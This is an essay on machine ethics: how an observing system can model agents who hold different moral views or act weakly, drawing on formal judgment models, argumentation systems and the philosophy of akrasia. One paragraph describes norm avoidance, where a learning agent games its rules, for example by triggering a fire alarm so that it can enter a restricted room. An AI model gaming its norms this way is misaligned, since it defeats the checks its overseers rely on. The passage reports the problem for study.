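# How machines can reason about agents who hold different ethical views or knowingly act against the best option

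## What can explain an act that looks wrong?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that can reason about right and wrong. Most work in the field concerns how a machine should choose its own actions. But a machine that deals with people or other programs also has to interpret what they do, and some of their actions will break the rules it follows. An agent that breaks those rules may hold a different moral view, may share the machine's view and act against it anyway, or may have the facts wrong. The correct explanation matters for predicting what the agent will do next, deciding how much blame is fair, and deciding whether the machine has any reason to rethink its own rules. Here, the *observer* is the system that interprets, and the *observed agent* is the person or program whose conduct it interprets.

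A physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and she says nothing. Psychologists use this case to study how people judge whistleblowers, and Wu and Dreher (2026) put it to five language models in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. Suppose the observer follows a principle from the American Medical Association's *AMA Code of Medical Ethics Guidebook*, under which physicians should strive to report colleagues who engage in fraud or deception. By that principle her silence is wrong, but the principle doesn't explain why she stayed silent, and there are at least six possible explanations.

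She may think silence was right. She might say that doctors depend on one another, and that a decent one raises the problem with the colleague in private. This would be moral disagreement, and it is a plausible reading. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), by DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, surveyed 1,891 American physicians and found that only 64 percent completely agreed that physicians should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. The question concerned unfit doctors, not fraud, and the rest include people who "somewhat" agreed. A physician who puts loyalty first will defend her silence to anyone she trusts. She will keep quiet the next time, even if she could report anonymously, and she will think less of a colleague who goes to the authorities. An observer that is sure of its own rule might call her morally ignorant, because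 she knows everything about the bills but does not know that silence about them is wrong.

She may also have the facts wrong. Perhaps she saw the invoices and took them for a billing convention, or for work that another doctor had done. If so, an explanation of the bills will surprise her, and she will probably report. She could also be mistaken about the wider situation. Among the 309 physicians in the survey who knew of an unfit colleague, 19 percent had at some point kept quiet because they thought someone else was dealing with it, and 15 percent because they thought nothing would come of a report. Fear of retribution came third, at 12 percent. The two most common reasons were beliefs about the world, true or false, and an observer that looks only for bad values or a lack of courage would miss both.

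The case philosophers have found hardest is one of fear, where the physician judges that she ought to report, is free to do so, and stays silent because she is afraid for her career. This is called weakness of will, or akrasia. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compared the weak-willed person, who has regrets and is easily persuaded to change, with someone who does wrong out of conviction and stands by the choice. Their actions look much the same, which Aristotle illustrated with an old joke that the Milesians are not stupid but do what stupid people do. He was writing about bodily pleasures, but the same signs seem to apply to fear. The frightened physician will agree with the observer about the rule, will apologise or make excuses, and can be expected to report once it is safe.

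Another physician knows the rule but does not care about it. When asked about the bills, she shows no regret, but she does not defend herself on principle either. She might report them for a reward, but a moral argument would not persuade her to. She is easy to confuse with the frightened physician. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) cites a study in which people explained in their own words why an insurance employee had kept quiet about colleagues' misleading advice. Self-interest appeared in 81 percent of the answers, and that label is broad enough to cover both physicians.

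She may instead think that reporting is admirable but beyond her duty, or what philosophers call supererogatory. This physician praises a colleague who reports, but feels no guilt about her own silence. Both she and the frightened physician might well report if it became easy and safe, so her lack of guilt is a better way to tell them apart.

The last possibility is that the physician's silence was hardly her choice. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act compulsory when its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Few threats fit that description. He also considers a tyrant who holds a man's family and orders him to do something shameful. Aristotle calls such acts mixed, but closer to voluntary, since the man does choose at the moment of acting. If the colleague has threatened the physician's child, her position is roughly the same,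 and she should speak up when the threat ends. Whether a threat is serious enough to count as coercion, and not just as a reason to be afraid, is a matter of degree. If her silence was instead a slip, because she wrote the complaint but sent it to a dead address, she will send it again when she finds out.

In real cases, silence about wrongdoing has a mix of these causes. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, used a survey of 42,020 US federal employees, of whom 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful conduct in the past year. They compared 1,764 who reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who did not report it. Employees who were more loyal to the organisation and their co-workers were less likely to report, as were those who doubted that the conduct was serious or provable. Employees more concerned for people outside the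 group were more likely to report, and each extra point on a five-point scale of this concern was associated with 1.32 times the odds of reporting. The loyalty result is less certain, because it became marginal once the researchers controlled for how frequent and how costly the wrongdoing was.

In their survey, fear of reprisal predicted what employees said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not whether they had reported. Fear may still matter, because employees who cared more about anonymity and protection reported less often. The employees also described their concerns after they had acted, a weakness that any observer will face. *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a review article, describes moral judgments that begin in intuition and emotion and only later acquire a logical justification. A physician who kept quiet out of fear may sincerely explain a month later that she did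 it out of loyalty. Her behavior when circumstances change is probably better evidence of her motive than her own account.

### Wrong by which standard?

People who study decisions call a choice *suboptimal* when another available option scores higher. The term is meaningless until someone specifies the scoring rule. The observer can score the physician's silence by its own ethics or by hers, and can apply either to the facts as they were or as she believed them to be.

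The philosopher Derek Parfit drew the second distinction by separating senses of the word "wrong", as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* explains. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. The evidence-relative sense replaces those beliefs with the ones that the available evidence gives decisive reasons to hold. A physician who never looked properly at suspicious invoices might therefore do wrong in the evidence-relative sense but not in the belief-relative sense. Parfit later added a "moral-belief-relative" sense, which also takes account of the agent's moral convictions.

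Here is how the silence fares. The physician who misread the bills and the one whose report went astray both share the observer's ethics.

| Why she stayed silent | Observer's ethics, true facts | Her ethics, true facts | Observer's ethics, her beliefs | Her ethics, her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She puts loyalty first | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| She thought the bills were honest | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
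| She was afraid | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| She does not care | wrong | no standard to apply | wrong | no standard to apply |
| She thinks reporting goes beyond duty | wrong | allowed, but not best | wrong | allowed, but not best |
| Her report went astray | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |

Coercion has no row because the verdict depends on whether the ethics in question makes allowance for threats.

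An observer that knows only the first column sees six identical wrongs. The loyal physician acted suboptimally by the observer's ethics but not by her own, and neither judgment refutes the other. An act can also be suboptimal without being wrong within a single ethics. The physician who thinks reporting goes beyond duty passed up what she considers the better act, yet by her own view she did nothing wrong. Only the frightened physician acted both suboptimally and wrongly by her own ethics as well as the observer's.

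### Beliefs, probabilities and values

Three of the four columns depend on things the observer cannot see. To fill them in, the observer needs what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict how they will act.

Since the attributions are uncertain, a natural way to handle them is with probabilities, which Bayes' rule revises as evidence comes in. For an explanation $h$ and new evidence $e$,

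$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The observer multiplies how plausible each explanation was beforehand by how likely it made the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. In an example with invented numbers, the observer starts with loyalty at 40 percent, a factual mistake at 30 and fear at 30. If all three predict silence equally well, the physician's silence does not change these figures. Then the hospital opens an anonymous reporting line and she uses it within a week. Suppose the chance of this was 60 percent if she was afraid and 5 percent under each of the other two explanations. Fear then rises to about 84 percent, while loyalty falls to 9 and a factual mistake to 7.

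The observer also needs some way to write down what the physician wants. *Utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose someone is deciding whether to report a fraud. Stopping it is worth 100 to her, reprisals for reporting are certain and subtract 20, and silence scores zero. If she thinks a report has a 50 percent chance of stopping the fraud, reporting scores 30 and she should report. If she thinks the chance is 10 percent, reporting scores minus 10 and she should stay silent. Her values are the same in both cases, so an observer that inferred them from her action alone would get them wrong in one case.

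Weakness of will is a problem for this formula. If $U$ measures what the physician judges best, reporting the fraud scores higher, and the formula wrongly predicts that the frightened physician reports it. If $U$ instead measures whatever moves her to act, including her fear, the prediction is correct, but the model cannot distinguish her from a woman who thinks that her career matters more than the fraud.

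### A perfect rule and a misread operator

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), argued that a machine must reason about other people's minds even if it follows sound rules. He imagined a robot in a room full of towers made of coloured soda cans. Its only moral rule is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The rule is so simple that the robot can apply it perfectly, so any wrong act must come from what the robot believes about the situation. Briggs described a series of designs that fail in this way.

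A robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower whose owner is absent. But it obeys when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, because it has no means of working out what going straight would do. A second version can work that out but believes whatever it hears, so it knocks the tower down when the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. A third version trusts its own sensors over the operator's word, but it still believes the operator's claim that the owner has given the red tower away.

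Briggs's last robot stops believing anything an operator says after one unethical order. Nobody can trick it any more, but this also makes it useless. An honest user who forgot which tower was which cannot explain the mistake, because the robot no longer believes anything the user says. The robot's rule about towers is sound, but it has no way to tell a liar from someone who is confused.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) make the same point in general terms in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*: even the best reasoner can reach false conclusions from false premises, for example when a machine fails to detect people it ought to protect. Briggs also points out that some premises concern other minds, and that the people who supply those premises may have reasons to lie.

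He proposed that the robot question the operator before treating the operator as unethical. It should confirm that the operator knows the rule, knows that the order will destroy a protected tower, and still wants the order carried out. He conceded that the operator's answers may be lies, and he offered no full solution to that problem.

The test would clear the physician who misread the bills, since she fails the second condition. It is much less useful for the others. The loyal physician knows that there is a rule about reporting, knows that her silence lets the fraud continue, and wants to stay silent. The indifferent physician meets the same conditions, and the frightened one arguably does too. The first condition is the problem, because a physician can know a rule without accepting it. To consider whether she accepts it, the machine must be able to describe an ethical view under which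 she would not, and work out what that view would have her do, while keeping its own ethical view.

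## How can a machine represent ethics it does not share?

A machine can store another agent's ethics as data, separately from the rules that govern its own conduct. A list of the agent's rules is not enough, because two people can accept the same rules and still resolve a conflict between them differently. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) divides an agent's ethics into two parts. The *theory of the good* contains its values and moral rules, which sort conduct into good and bad. The *theory of the right* contains the principles it uses to decide what to do, given those values, its desires and its abilities. In the paper's example, a starving orphan takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad according to the theory of the good, but some philosophers would still find this theft acceptable based on a theory of the right.

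Both theories are inputs to what Cointe and colleagues call the ethical judgment process. An agent can run this process on its own options to decide what to do. It can also run it with another agent's beliefs, rules or principles in place of its own, to work out what would be right from that agent's point of view without changing its own ethics.

### From a situation to a verdict

In the first step, *awareness*, the agent forms beliefs about its situation and desires about what should happen. The physician who discovered her colleague's false bills would believe that he is committing fraud and want to protect her career. In the next step, *evaluation*, the agent goes through the actions it knows, each of which has conditions and consequences. It makes one list of the actions it can carry out and another of those that would satisfy a desire. The frightened physician can report the fraud, but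 reporting is not on her list of desirable actions.

The *goodness* stage uses two kinds of moral knowledge. A *value support* connects an action in a certain situation with a value. Giving something to an agent α, for instance, supports generosity if the giver believes that α is poor, which Cointe and colleagues write as

$$\langle\langle \mathrm{give}(\alpha), \{\mathrm{belief}(\mathrm{poor}(\alpha))\}\rangle, \mathrm{generosity}\rangle$$

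A *moral rule* attaches a valuation to an action or a value. Examples are that killing a human is immoral and that being honest with a liar is "quite good". The format is meant to suit rival moral theories. A virtue ethicist would write general rules about values, a deontologist would write specific rules about actions, and a consequentialist would write rules about results. The output is a set of moral actions, which may include some that the agent doesn't want to do or can't do.

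In the *rightness* stage, the agent applies its ethical principles. Each principle is a function that returns true or false for an action, depending on whether the action is possible, desired and moral. Principles can conflict, so the agent ranks them. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes the ranking as a series of filters. The agent discards the actions that fail its highest-ranked principle, applies the next principle to the rest, and continues until one action remains.

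Cointe and colleagues work through a case adapted from Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. A man is hiding in B's house from a killer. The killer asks B where the man is, and threatens to kill B if he does not cooperate. B's moral rules tell him to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants no trouble with the killer. He can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and he knows three principles:

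1. Do an action if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire supports it.
2. Avoid an action if at least one moral rule forbids it.
3. Follow the doctrine of double effect. An act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if the act itself is good or neutral, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a proportionately serious reason to allow it.

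| | Supported by a rule or desire | Forbidden by no rule | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | passes | fails | passes |
| Lie | passes | fails | fails |
| Refuse to answer | passes | passes | passes |

B ranks double effect first, then the ban on forbidden actions, then the permissive principle. Double effect rules out lying, and the ban then rules out telling the truth, so B should refuse to answer. Without a rule that ties are settled by the next principle, telling the truth and refusing would both count as right, and B would face what Cointe and colleagues call a dilemma.

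Refusing passes every test in the table, so it would win under any ranking. The example therefore shows how the filters work but not why their order matters. It also depends heavily on the table's entries. In one of them, B can tell a killer where to find his victim and still satisfy the doctrine of double effect. Perhaps the reasoning is that truthfulness is good in itself and that B's own life is a serious enough reason, but Cointe and colleagues don't derive the entry, and a stricter reader of the doctrine could reject it. In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier criticise the process on this ground, saying that it doesn't spell out how an action comes to count as right or moral and that it leaves out causality. Double effect requires causality, because it depends on whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

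### Judging from another agent's position

An observer that knows only what the other agent did has to run the process on its own beliefs, desires and ethics, and check whether the act is among those it considers right. Cointe and colleagues call this *blind* judgment. An observer that knows more can make a *partially informed* judgment by replacing one part of its own input with the other agent's:

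- **The situation.** The observer adopts the other agent's beliefs and desires but keeps its own ethics. It can then ask whether silence was right for a physician who thought the bills were honest.
- **The theory of the good.** The observer adopts the other agent's values and moral rules. This is how someone outside medicine can judge a physician by the medical code, whose duties apply to her and not to the observer.
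- **The theory of the right.** The observer adopts the other agent's principles and their ranking, and sees how that agent would balance rules against desires. It can use the same method to estimate how the other agent would judge the observer.

In a *fully informed* judgment the observer replaces everything. It reruns the other agent's whole reasoning and checks whether the conduct fits the result.

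Cointe and colleagues tried this out in a small program about Robin Hood. They wrote it in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer finds the conclusions that satisfy them all. The characters can give, steal, tax, court or wait. Robin Hood wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. His moral rule is that generosity to the poor is moral, and the only poor person he knows of is Paul.

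Robin Hood has six ranked principles. The highest accepts only actions that are possible, moral and desired, and nothing qualifies, because he has no desire to give Paul money and no moral rule in favour of courting Marian. The second accepts actions that are possible, moral and not unwanted. Only giving money to Paul qualifies, so that is the right thing for him to do. The third accepts actions that are possible, desired and not immoral, which include courting Marian and robbing Prince John or Peter. If Robin Hood had ranked the third principle above the second, robbery and courtship would have been right for him and charity would not, even with the same beliefs, desires and moral rules. An observer that copied only his moral rules could not predict this difference.

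Little John then gives money to Peter, whom Robin Hood believes to be rich. In a blind judgment, the program labels Little John unethical because the gift is not among the actions that Robin Hood considers right. Next, Cointe and colleagues replace Robin Hood's beliefs with Little John's, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, but keep Robin Hood's ethics. This time the program labels Little John ethical. Like the physician who misread the bills, Little John acted on the same moral view as his judge but on different information.

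The blind verdict is also harsher than the word "unethical" suggests, because the program applies that label to any act outside the set of right actions. If Little John had sat still, the program would have labelled that unethical too. In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018) give a similar example with a single principle, under which courting Marian is ethical only when Robin Hood can't give money to a peasant. Such a process treats every failure to do the best thing as a wrong. It would condemn a physician for not reporting, even if she thinks that reporting is admirable but beyond her duty, unless someone wrote a principle that allows for her view.

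### Two verdicts on one act

An observer could run two of these judgments on the physician's silence, one by its own ethics and one by hers, and compare them. It would use her beliefs both times, so that a mistake about the bills couldn't explain the result. Cointe and colleagues don't propose this comparison as a test of motives, so using it as one is an inference from their model.

As in the earlier table, the loyal physician's silence is then wrong only by the observer's ethics, which suggests moral disagreement. The frightened physician's silence is also wrong by her own ethics, because she ranks duty above her own comfort, which suggests she knew it was wrong. A physician could also do something the observer thinks is right but she thinks is wrong, for example if she believes in loyalty but reports her colleague out of spite. An observer that judged only by its own ethics would not detect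 anything unusual.

When an agent seems to violate her own ethics, though, the observer may have the wrong model of her. It may know the physician's moral rules but be mistaken about how she ranks her principles. Her fear enters the process as a desire to avoid trouble. If she ranks desire above duty, her silence is right by her own theory of the right, and she is more like the indifferent physician than the frightened one.

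The model's design supports this reading, because the same process judges actions and chooses them. Boissier and colleagues describe an ethical agent as one that intends to do whatever is right by its most preferred principle. Such an agent never knowingly does what it judges to be worse. If it appears to, the observer must have misread its beliefs, its rules or its ranking of principles. The process can therefore detect a gap between someone's ethics and her conduct, but it has no component that would produce such a gap. To represent weakness of will, an observer has to add one.

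Comparing verdicts can also help locate the source of a disagreement. Boissier and colleagues point out that when an act fails by the observer's ethics, the observer cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the two agents differ over the good, the right or the situation. Replacing one of these parts at a time narrows down the source, but sometimes leaves more than one explanation. Either Little John's beliefs or a moral rule that praises giving to anyone, rich or poor, would be enough to clear him, and someone who saw only the gift could not tell which explained it. Robin Hood gets the right answer because the programmers gave him Little John's beliefs.

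### What the observer must already know

In real cases the observer has to get this information from somewhere, but Cointe and colleagues leave the question of how outside the scope of their work. Boissier and colleagues consider communication and observation, and conclude that observation has to be the basis because agents will not always communicate. One of their examples shows a difficulty with learning values this way. Little John thinks it immoral to steal from the poor, and Friar Tuck thinks it immoral to steal from anyone. Whenever Little John watches Friar Tuck, he sees him obey the rule against robbing the poor, so he has no evidence that Friar Tuck's rule is stricter. Friar Tuck learns of the difference as soon as Little John robs a rich man. The agent with the stricter rule may therefore know about a disagreement that the other has no reason to suspect.

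The process also assumes a shared moral vocabulary: agents can have different rules and principles, but they all draw on the same list of values and the same list of valuations. An observer can represent someone who cares little about honesty, but not someone who lives by a value missing from the list. If the list omitted professional loyalty, the observer would have to explain the loyal physician's silence some other way, and self-interest would be an obvious but unfair explanation. Cointe and colleagues mention agents with different vocabularies only as a possibility for future work.

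The process also cannot represent degrees of desire, ability or rightness. An agent that narrowly misses the right action gets the same verdict as one that does something terrible. Cointe and colleagues hoped to develop a quantitative version, which could also measure how similar two ethics are.

Bonnemains and colleagues add a third verdict, "undetermined", to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Their consequentialist test, for example, returns it when one of two options does more good but the other does less harm. An observer with incomplete knowledge of someone's ethics could also use this verdict, although Bonnemains and colleagues designed it for an agent judging its own dilemma and knowing all its options and their effects.

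Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, represent an agent's ethics with numbers. Each agent gives every value a weight, which acts as a minimum standard, and scores each proposition about the world against every value. It accepts a proposition only if each score is at least the weight for that value. For example, an agent that requires at least 1 on privacy and 2 on law enforcement rejects a proposition that scores 2 on privacy and 1 on law enforcement, but accepts one that scores 1 and 3. Two agents with quite different weights can accept the same proposition, so agreement about a single case is weak evidence that they share an ethics. The weights represent how much an agent cares about each value, but the agent still either accepts or rejects a proposition outright. Wyner and colleagues also treat an agent's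 assessments as private, so an observer still has no direct access to them.

### From judgments to trust

A practical reason to judge other agents is to decide which of them to work with. Chaput and colleagues observe that even a perfectly ethical machine would have to deal with others that have different ethical preferences or none. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, gave their agents a way to turn judgments into trust, and Boissier and colleagues set out the details. The observer judges each act it sees and calculates

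$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the acts it judges right}}{\text{total weight of all the acts it judges}}$$

The weights can reflect how recent an act is or how much it mattered. The score determines the observer's *image* of the other agent. In Boissier and colleagues' program, the image is "improper" for a score below 0.4, "neutral" from 0.4 up to 0.6, and "congruent" for anything higher. The observer trusts the agent once the image reaches a chosen threshold. The observer can also keep separate images for separate groups of rules, and so trust an agent's honesty but not its concern for the environment.

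Judging others is an action, so an agent's ethics can include rules for how to do it. Boissier and colleagues suggest that a forgiving observer would give more weight to recent acts, and that a tolerant one would apply a low standard until it had seen enough to judge.

They tested the method in a simulated asset market. Some of the trading agents belonged to three groups with different theories of the good, and others placed random orders to keep the market busy. One agent judged the rest. Its scores for agents with the same ethics stayed close together, and the scores of most other agents drifted slowly towards a level that depended on what they traded. Some of the random traders dealt only in assets the judge approved of, or only in assets it disapproved of. Their scores stayed at 1 or 0 because no trade they could make would change them.

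A trader that acts at random can therefore earn a perfect ethical score. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that their model checks whether behaviour conforms to an ethics and does not assess intentions. This may be good enough for some purposes, since a trader that can only buy approved assets is safe to deal with regardless of its reasons. The score would become misleading if the trader could buy other assets.

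The test also scored everyone by the judge's own ethics, so the loyal physician and the frightened one looked equally bad. But the definitions allow an observer to judge by another agent's rules if it has a representation of them, so it could keep a second score for how well each agent lives up to its own ethics. The loyal physician would score well on this. The observer would still disapprove of her silence, but it could predict her actions from what she believes is right, which is harder with someone who abandons her principles when afraid.

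### Stakeholders as sources of arguments

A machine that stores several people's ethics may have to act on them together, and they will conflict. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Nallur (2020) called it an open question which norms a machine should follow when agents disagree. One proposal, the Jiminy system, represents each stakeholder as a source of moral arguments, without having to identify which moral theory the arguments come from.

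Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, illustrate the idea with a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, in a place where that is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders supply these arguments:

- The parents want to hear about bad behaviour, and once they know about it nobody should call the police.
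- The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers, which means not reporting them unless the law requires it.
- The law treats the smoking as illegal behaviour and requires an alert to the police.
- The child argues that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.

The system represents these arguments as a graph of which ones attack which, then looks for sets of arguments that do not conflict with one another and can together counter every attack from outside the set. The house's observations indicate that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the child's argument. Two sets meet these conditions, one containing the law's argument and the other containing the parents' and the manufacturer's. Both include the observation about recreational use.

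To choose between the sets, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. They try two ways of comparing the sets. The first requires that for every value in the losing set, the winning set has a value at least as important. This method favors calling the police, because no value outranks legality. The second compares each set with the least important value in the other. Both sets include health, so the result is a tie. Someone has to choose the method as well as the ranking, and Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given.

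The graph does separate arguments about what to do from arguments about the state of the world, a distinction by Liao and colleagues that a verdict alone hides. The child's objection depends on a medical purpose, which the house can check. The parents and the law disagree about involving the police even though the child's smoking is not in dispute, so a better sensor would not resolve their disagreement. An observer with access to people's arguments can therefore see whether a dispute is about facts or ethics, whereas the judgment process would have to test one substitution after another to find out.

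*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuller version with three ways to settle a dilemma. The system first examines how the stakeholders' arguments affect one another. If that fails, it combines their norms, since one party's knowledge may fill a gap in another's. If the dilemma remains, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the context. Stakeholders have to foresee morally sensitive situations and write norms for them in advance. Even after all three steps, the system may be left with more than one recommendation.

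Jiminy is a way to reach a joint recommendation, but it is less useful for interpreting the stakeholders' own actions. It represents the parents by the norms they supply. If they found out about the marijuana and did nothing, the system could not represent whether they had changed their minds or failed to act on their own rule.

A recent successor, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), returns to conduct by combining Jiminy-style advisors with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The advisors argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the learning agent takes account of the result. Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which the agent learns to game the norms. For example, a robot that may enter a room only in an emergency might set off the fire alarm so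 that it can go in. An observer that checked only whether the robot had entered without an emergency alarm would find no violation.

People usually have to write the norms and exceptions for such a system by hand. To reduce this work, Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments behind an advisor's decisions, including reasons that suspend a norm and reasons that reinstate it. This begins to address the most serious limitation of the judgment process, which is that the observer must already know the other agent's ethics. But the algorithm works only if the decisions reflect what the advisor thinks is right. If the data recorded what a frightened physician did rather than what she thought she should have done, the algorithm would presumably represent her ethics as allowing silence whenever reporting is dangerous.

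## Can someone knowingly choose the worse option?

An agent that follows Cointe and colleagues' process always intends whatever it judges right, so it can never be weak-willed. Socrates thought the same was true of people. In Plato's *Protagoras* he says that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. If he is right, fear cannot make the physician act against her judgment. When she keeps quiet about her colleague's false bills, she must think at that moment that silence is best, and if she is mistaken, she is acting from ignorance.

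Most people can think of times when they knowingly chose the worse option, yet it is tempting to deny that anyone can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) uses three cases to explain why. Julie picks the more expensive of two options, and Jimmy picks a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal that he judges healthier. Neither choice is odd, because price and health are only two considerations among many. Joseph does one thing while convinced that another would be better all things considered. People start to doubt this case, suspecting that Joseph doesn't really think the other option is better, or only thinks that other people would consider it better. Philosophers call an overall verdict like his the agent's *better judgment*, and the puzzle is why it should be harder to act against than a judgment about health.

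### Hare's argument

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare had an explanation, set out in a book of 1952, and it led him back to Socrates. Applied to the physician, his argument goes as follows:

1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to report" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me report."
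4. So "I ought to report" entails "Let me report", and anyone who accepts the judgment must accept the command.
5. Sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able.

For Hare, it follows that if a physician could report now and doesn't, she does not really judge that she ought to. He thought that this conclusion about her judgment followed from her action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, he was not just saying that actions are the best evidence of people's principles.

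Hare allowed for two kinds of apparent weakness of will. In the first, the agent is unable to do otherwise. Hare thought Medea was such a case, because her emotions left her powerless. In the second, the agent uses "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense. The physician who says "I know I ought to report" in this sense means only that most people, or the medical authorities, would say the physician ought to.

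An observer that accepted Hare's view would have one fewer explanation to consider. In the earlier example, it would have to divide the 30 percent given to fear between a physician too frightened to be able to report and one who never really thought she should. It would give weakness a probability of zero, and no later apology could change that, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If Hare was wrong, the observer would keep mistaking weak people for hypocrites or victims of compulsion, however much evidence it saw.

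Hare was probably wrong. J. L. Austin described a dinner at which each guest is due one segment of an ice-cream bombe, and he takes two. He doesn't lose control or snatch at the food. People often give in to temptation, he wrote, "with calm and even with finesse". Some people do pay lip service to standards they don't hold, but that probably doesn't explain everyone who stays on the sofa when they think they should be working. The weak point in the argument seems to be step 5, which Hare called a tautology. A soldier can sincerely accept an order and still fail to carry it out when the time comes.

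Hare thought the only alternative was to give up the idea that judgments about what is best guide action. Michael Bratman calls that position extreme externalism and also dislikes it. On this view, thinking about what is best is like thinking about what is chic, which affects the choices only of people who happen to care. Failing to do what one thinks best would then be no stranger than wearing something one doesn't think is chic.

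A second encyclopedia entry, also titled *Weakness of Will*, mentions an intermediate position, Michael Smith's proposal that an agent is either motivated to follow her better judgment or is irrational in practical matters. On this view, the link between judgment and action is a standard that people can fail to meet. The frightened physician sincerely judges which option is better but fails to meet this standard.

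### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson wanted to keep a strong link between judgment and action and still allow for weakness. In an essay of 1970 he defined a weak-willed or "incontinent" action by three conditions: the agent does it intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better all things considered. He thought it certain that such actions exist, though he admitted that nobody could prove it. But their existence seems to conflict with two principles that he also found hard to give up:

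- **P1.** If an agent wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes himself free to do either, then he will intentionally do *a* if he does either of them intentionally.
- **P2.** If an agent judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then he wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** There are incontinent actions.

Let *a* be reporting the fraud and *b* be staying silent. The physician judges that reporting would be better, so by P2 she wants to report more than she wants to stay silent. She believes she is free to do either, so by P1 she will report if she intentionally does either. But she intentionally stays silent. P1 and P2 together appear to imply that no one can act this way, which would contradict P3, the claim that some people do.

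Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgments that use the word "better". An all-things-considered judgment is conditional: *given all the reasons I know of, reporting is better than silence*. The judgment in P2 is unconditional: *reporting is better than silence*. The first does not entail the second. A juror can accept that all the evidence points to guilt and still not conclude that the defendant did it. The juror would be unreasonable but would not be contradicting himself.

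The frightened physician concludes that her reasons taken together favour reporting. She then judges unconditionally that silence is better, and acts on that judgment. P1 and P2 both hold, because her action matches her unconditional judgment. Her fault is that she breaks Davidson's principle of continence, under which people should do whatever they judge best given all the relevant reasons.

Followers of Hare and Davidson would draw different conclusions about someone who says, "Taking everything into account, I ought to report", and then stays silent. A follower of Hare would conclude that she did not mean it or could not report. A follower of Davidson can accept that she was sincere and able to report, and would infer only that, when she acted, she had also judged silence better outright.

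Robert Audi and Michael Bratman objected in 1979 that Davidson's account does not go far enough. In Bratman's example, Sam sits late at night with a bottle of wine. He judges that it would be better to abstain, because another glass will give him a headache and he needs to be rested for an important task, but he drinks anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has decided outright that drinking is better. But Sam might think, even as he pours, that drinking is simply a bad idea. Davidson's principles rule out this case, as Hare's do. The objection seems right, and if such cases exist, any model of weakness needs to allow a gap between a person's final judgment and his action, as well as a gap between two judgments.

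Some philosophers would allow for this Sam by denying that people must judge an action good to do it intentionally. David Velleman argues that people can intentionally aim at what is bad. A milder suggestion is that an emotion can make an action seem worth doing even if the agent never judges that it is. That fits the frightened physician quite well, since fear could make silence attractive without changing her mind about it.

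Gary Watson doubted instead that weak-willed people act freely. If the physician could have resisted her fear, we need to explain why she didn't. If she chose not to, or thought that resisting wasn't worth the effort, she had changed her judgment. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, she made a mistake, which is a different failing. Watson concluded that she was unable to resist. In his view, she differs from a compulsive person because normal self-control would have been enough, and she is to blame for not having developed it. His argument assumes that a lack of effort always has some further explanation, which is open to doubt. But if Watson is right, a machine observing one person can't tell weakness from compulsion unless it also knows how much fear people with normal self-control can withstand.

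### Broken resolutions

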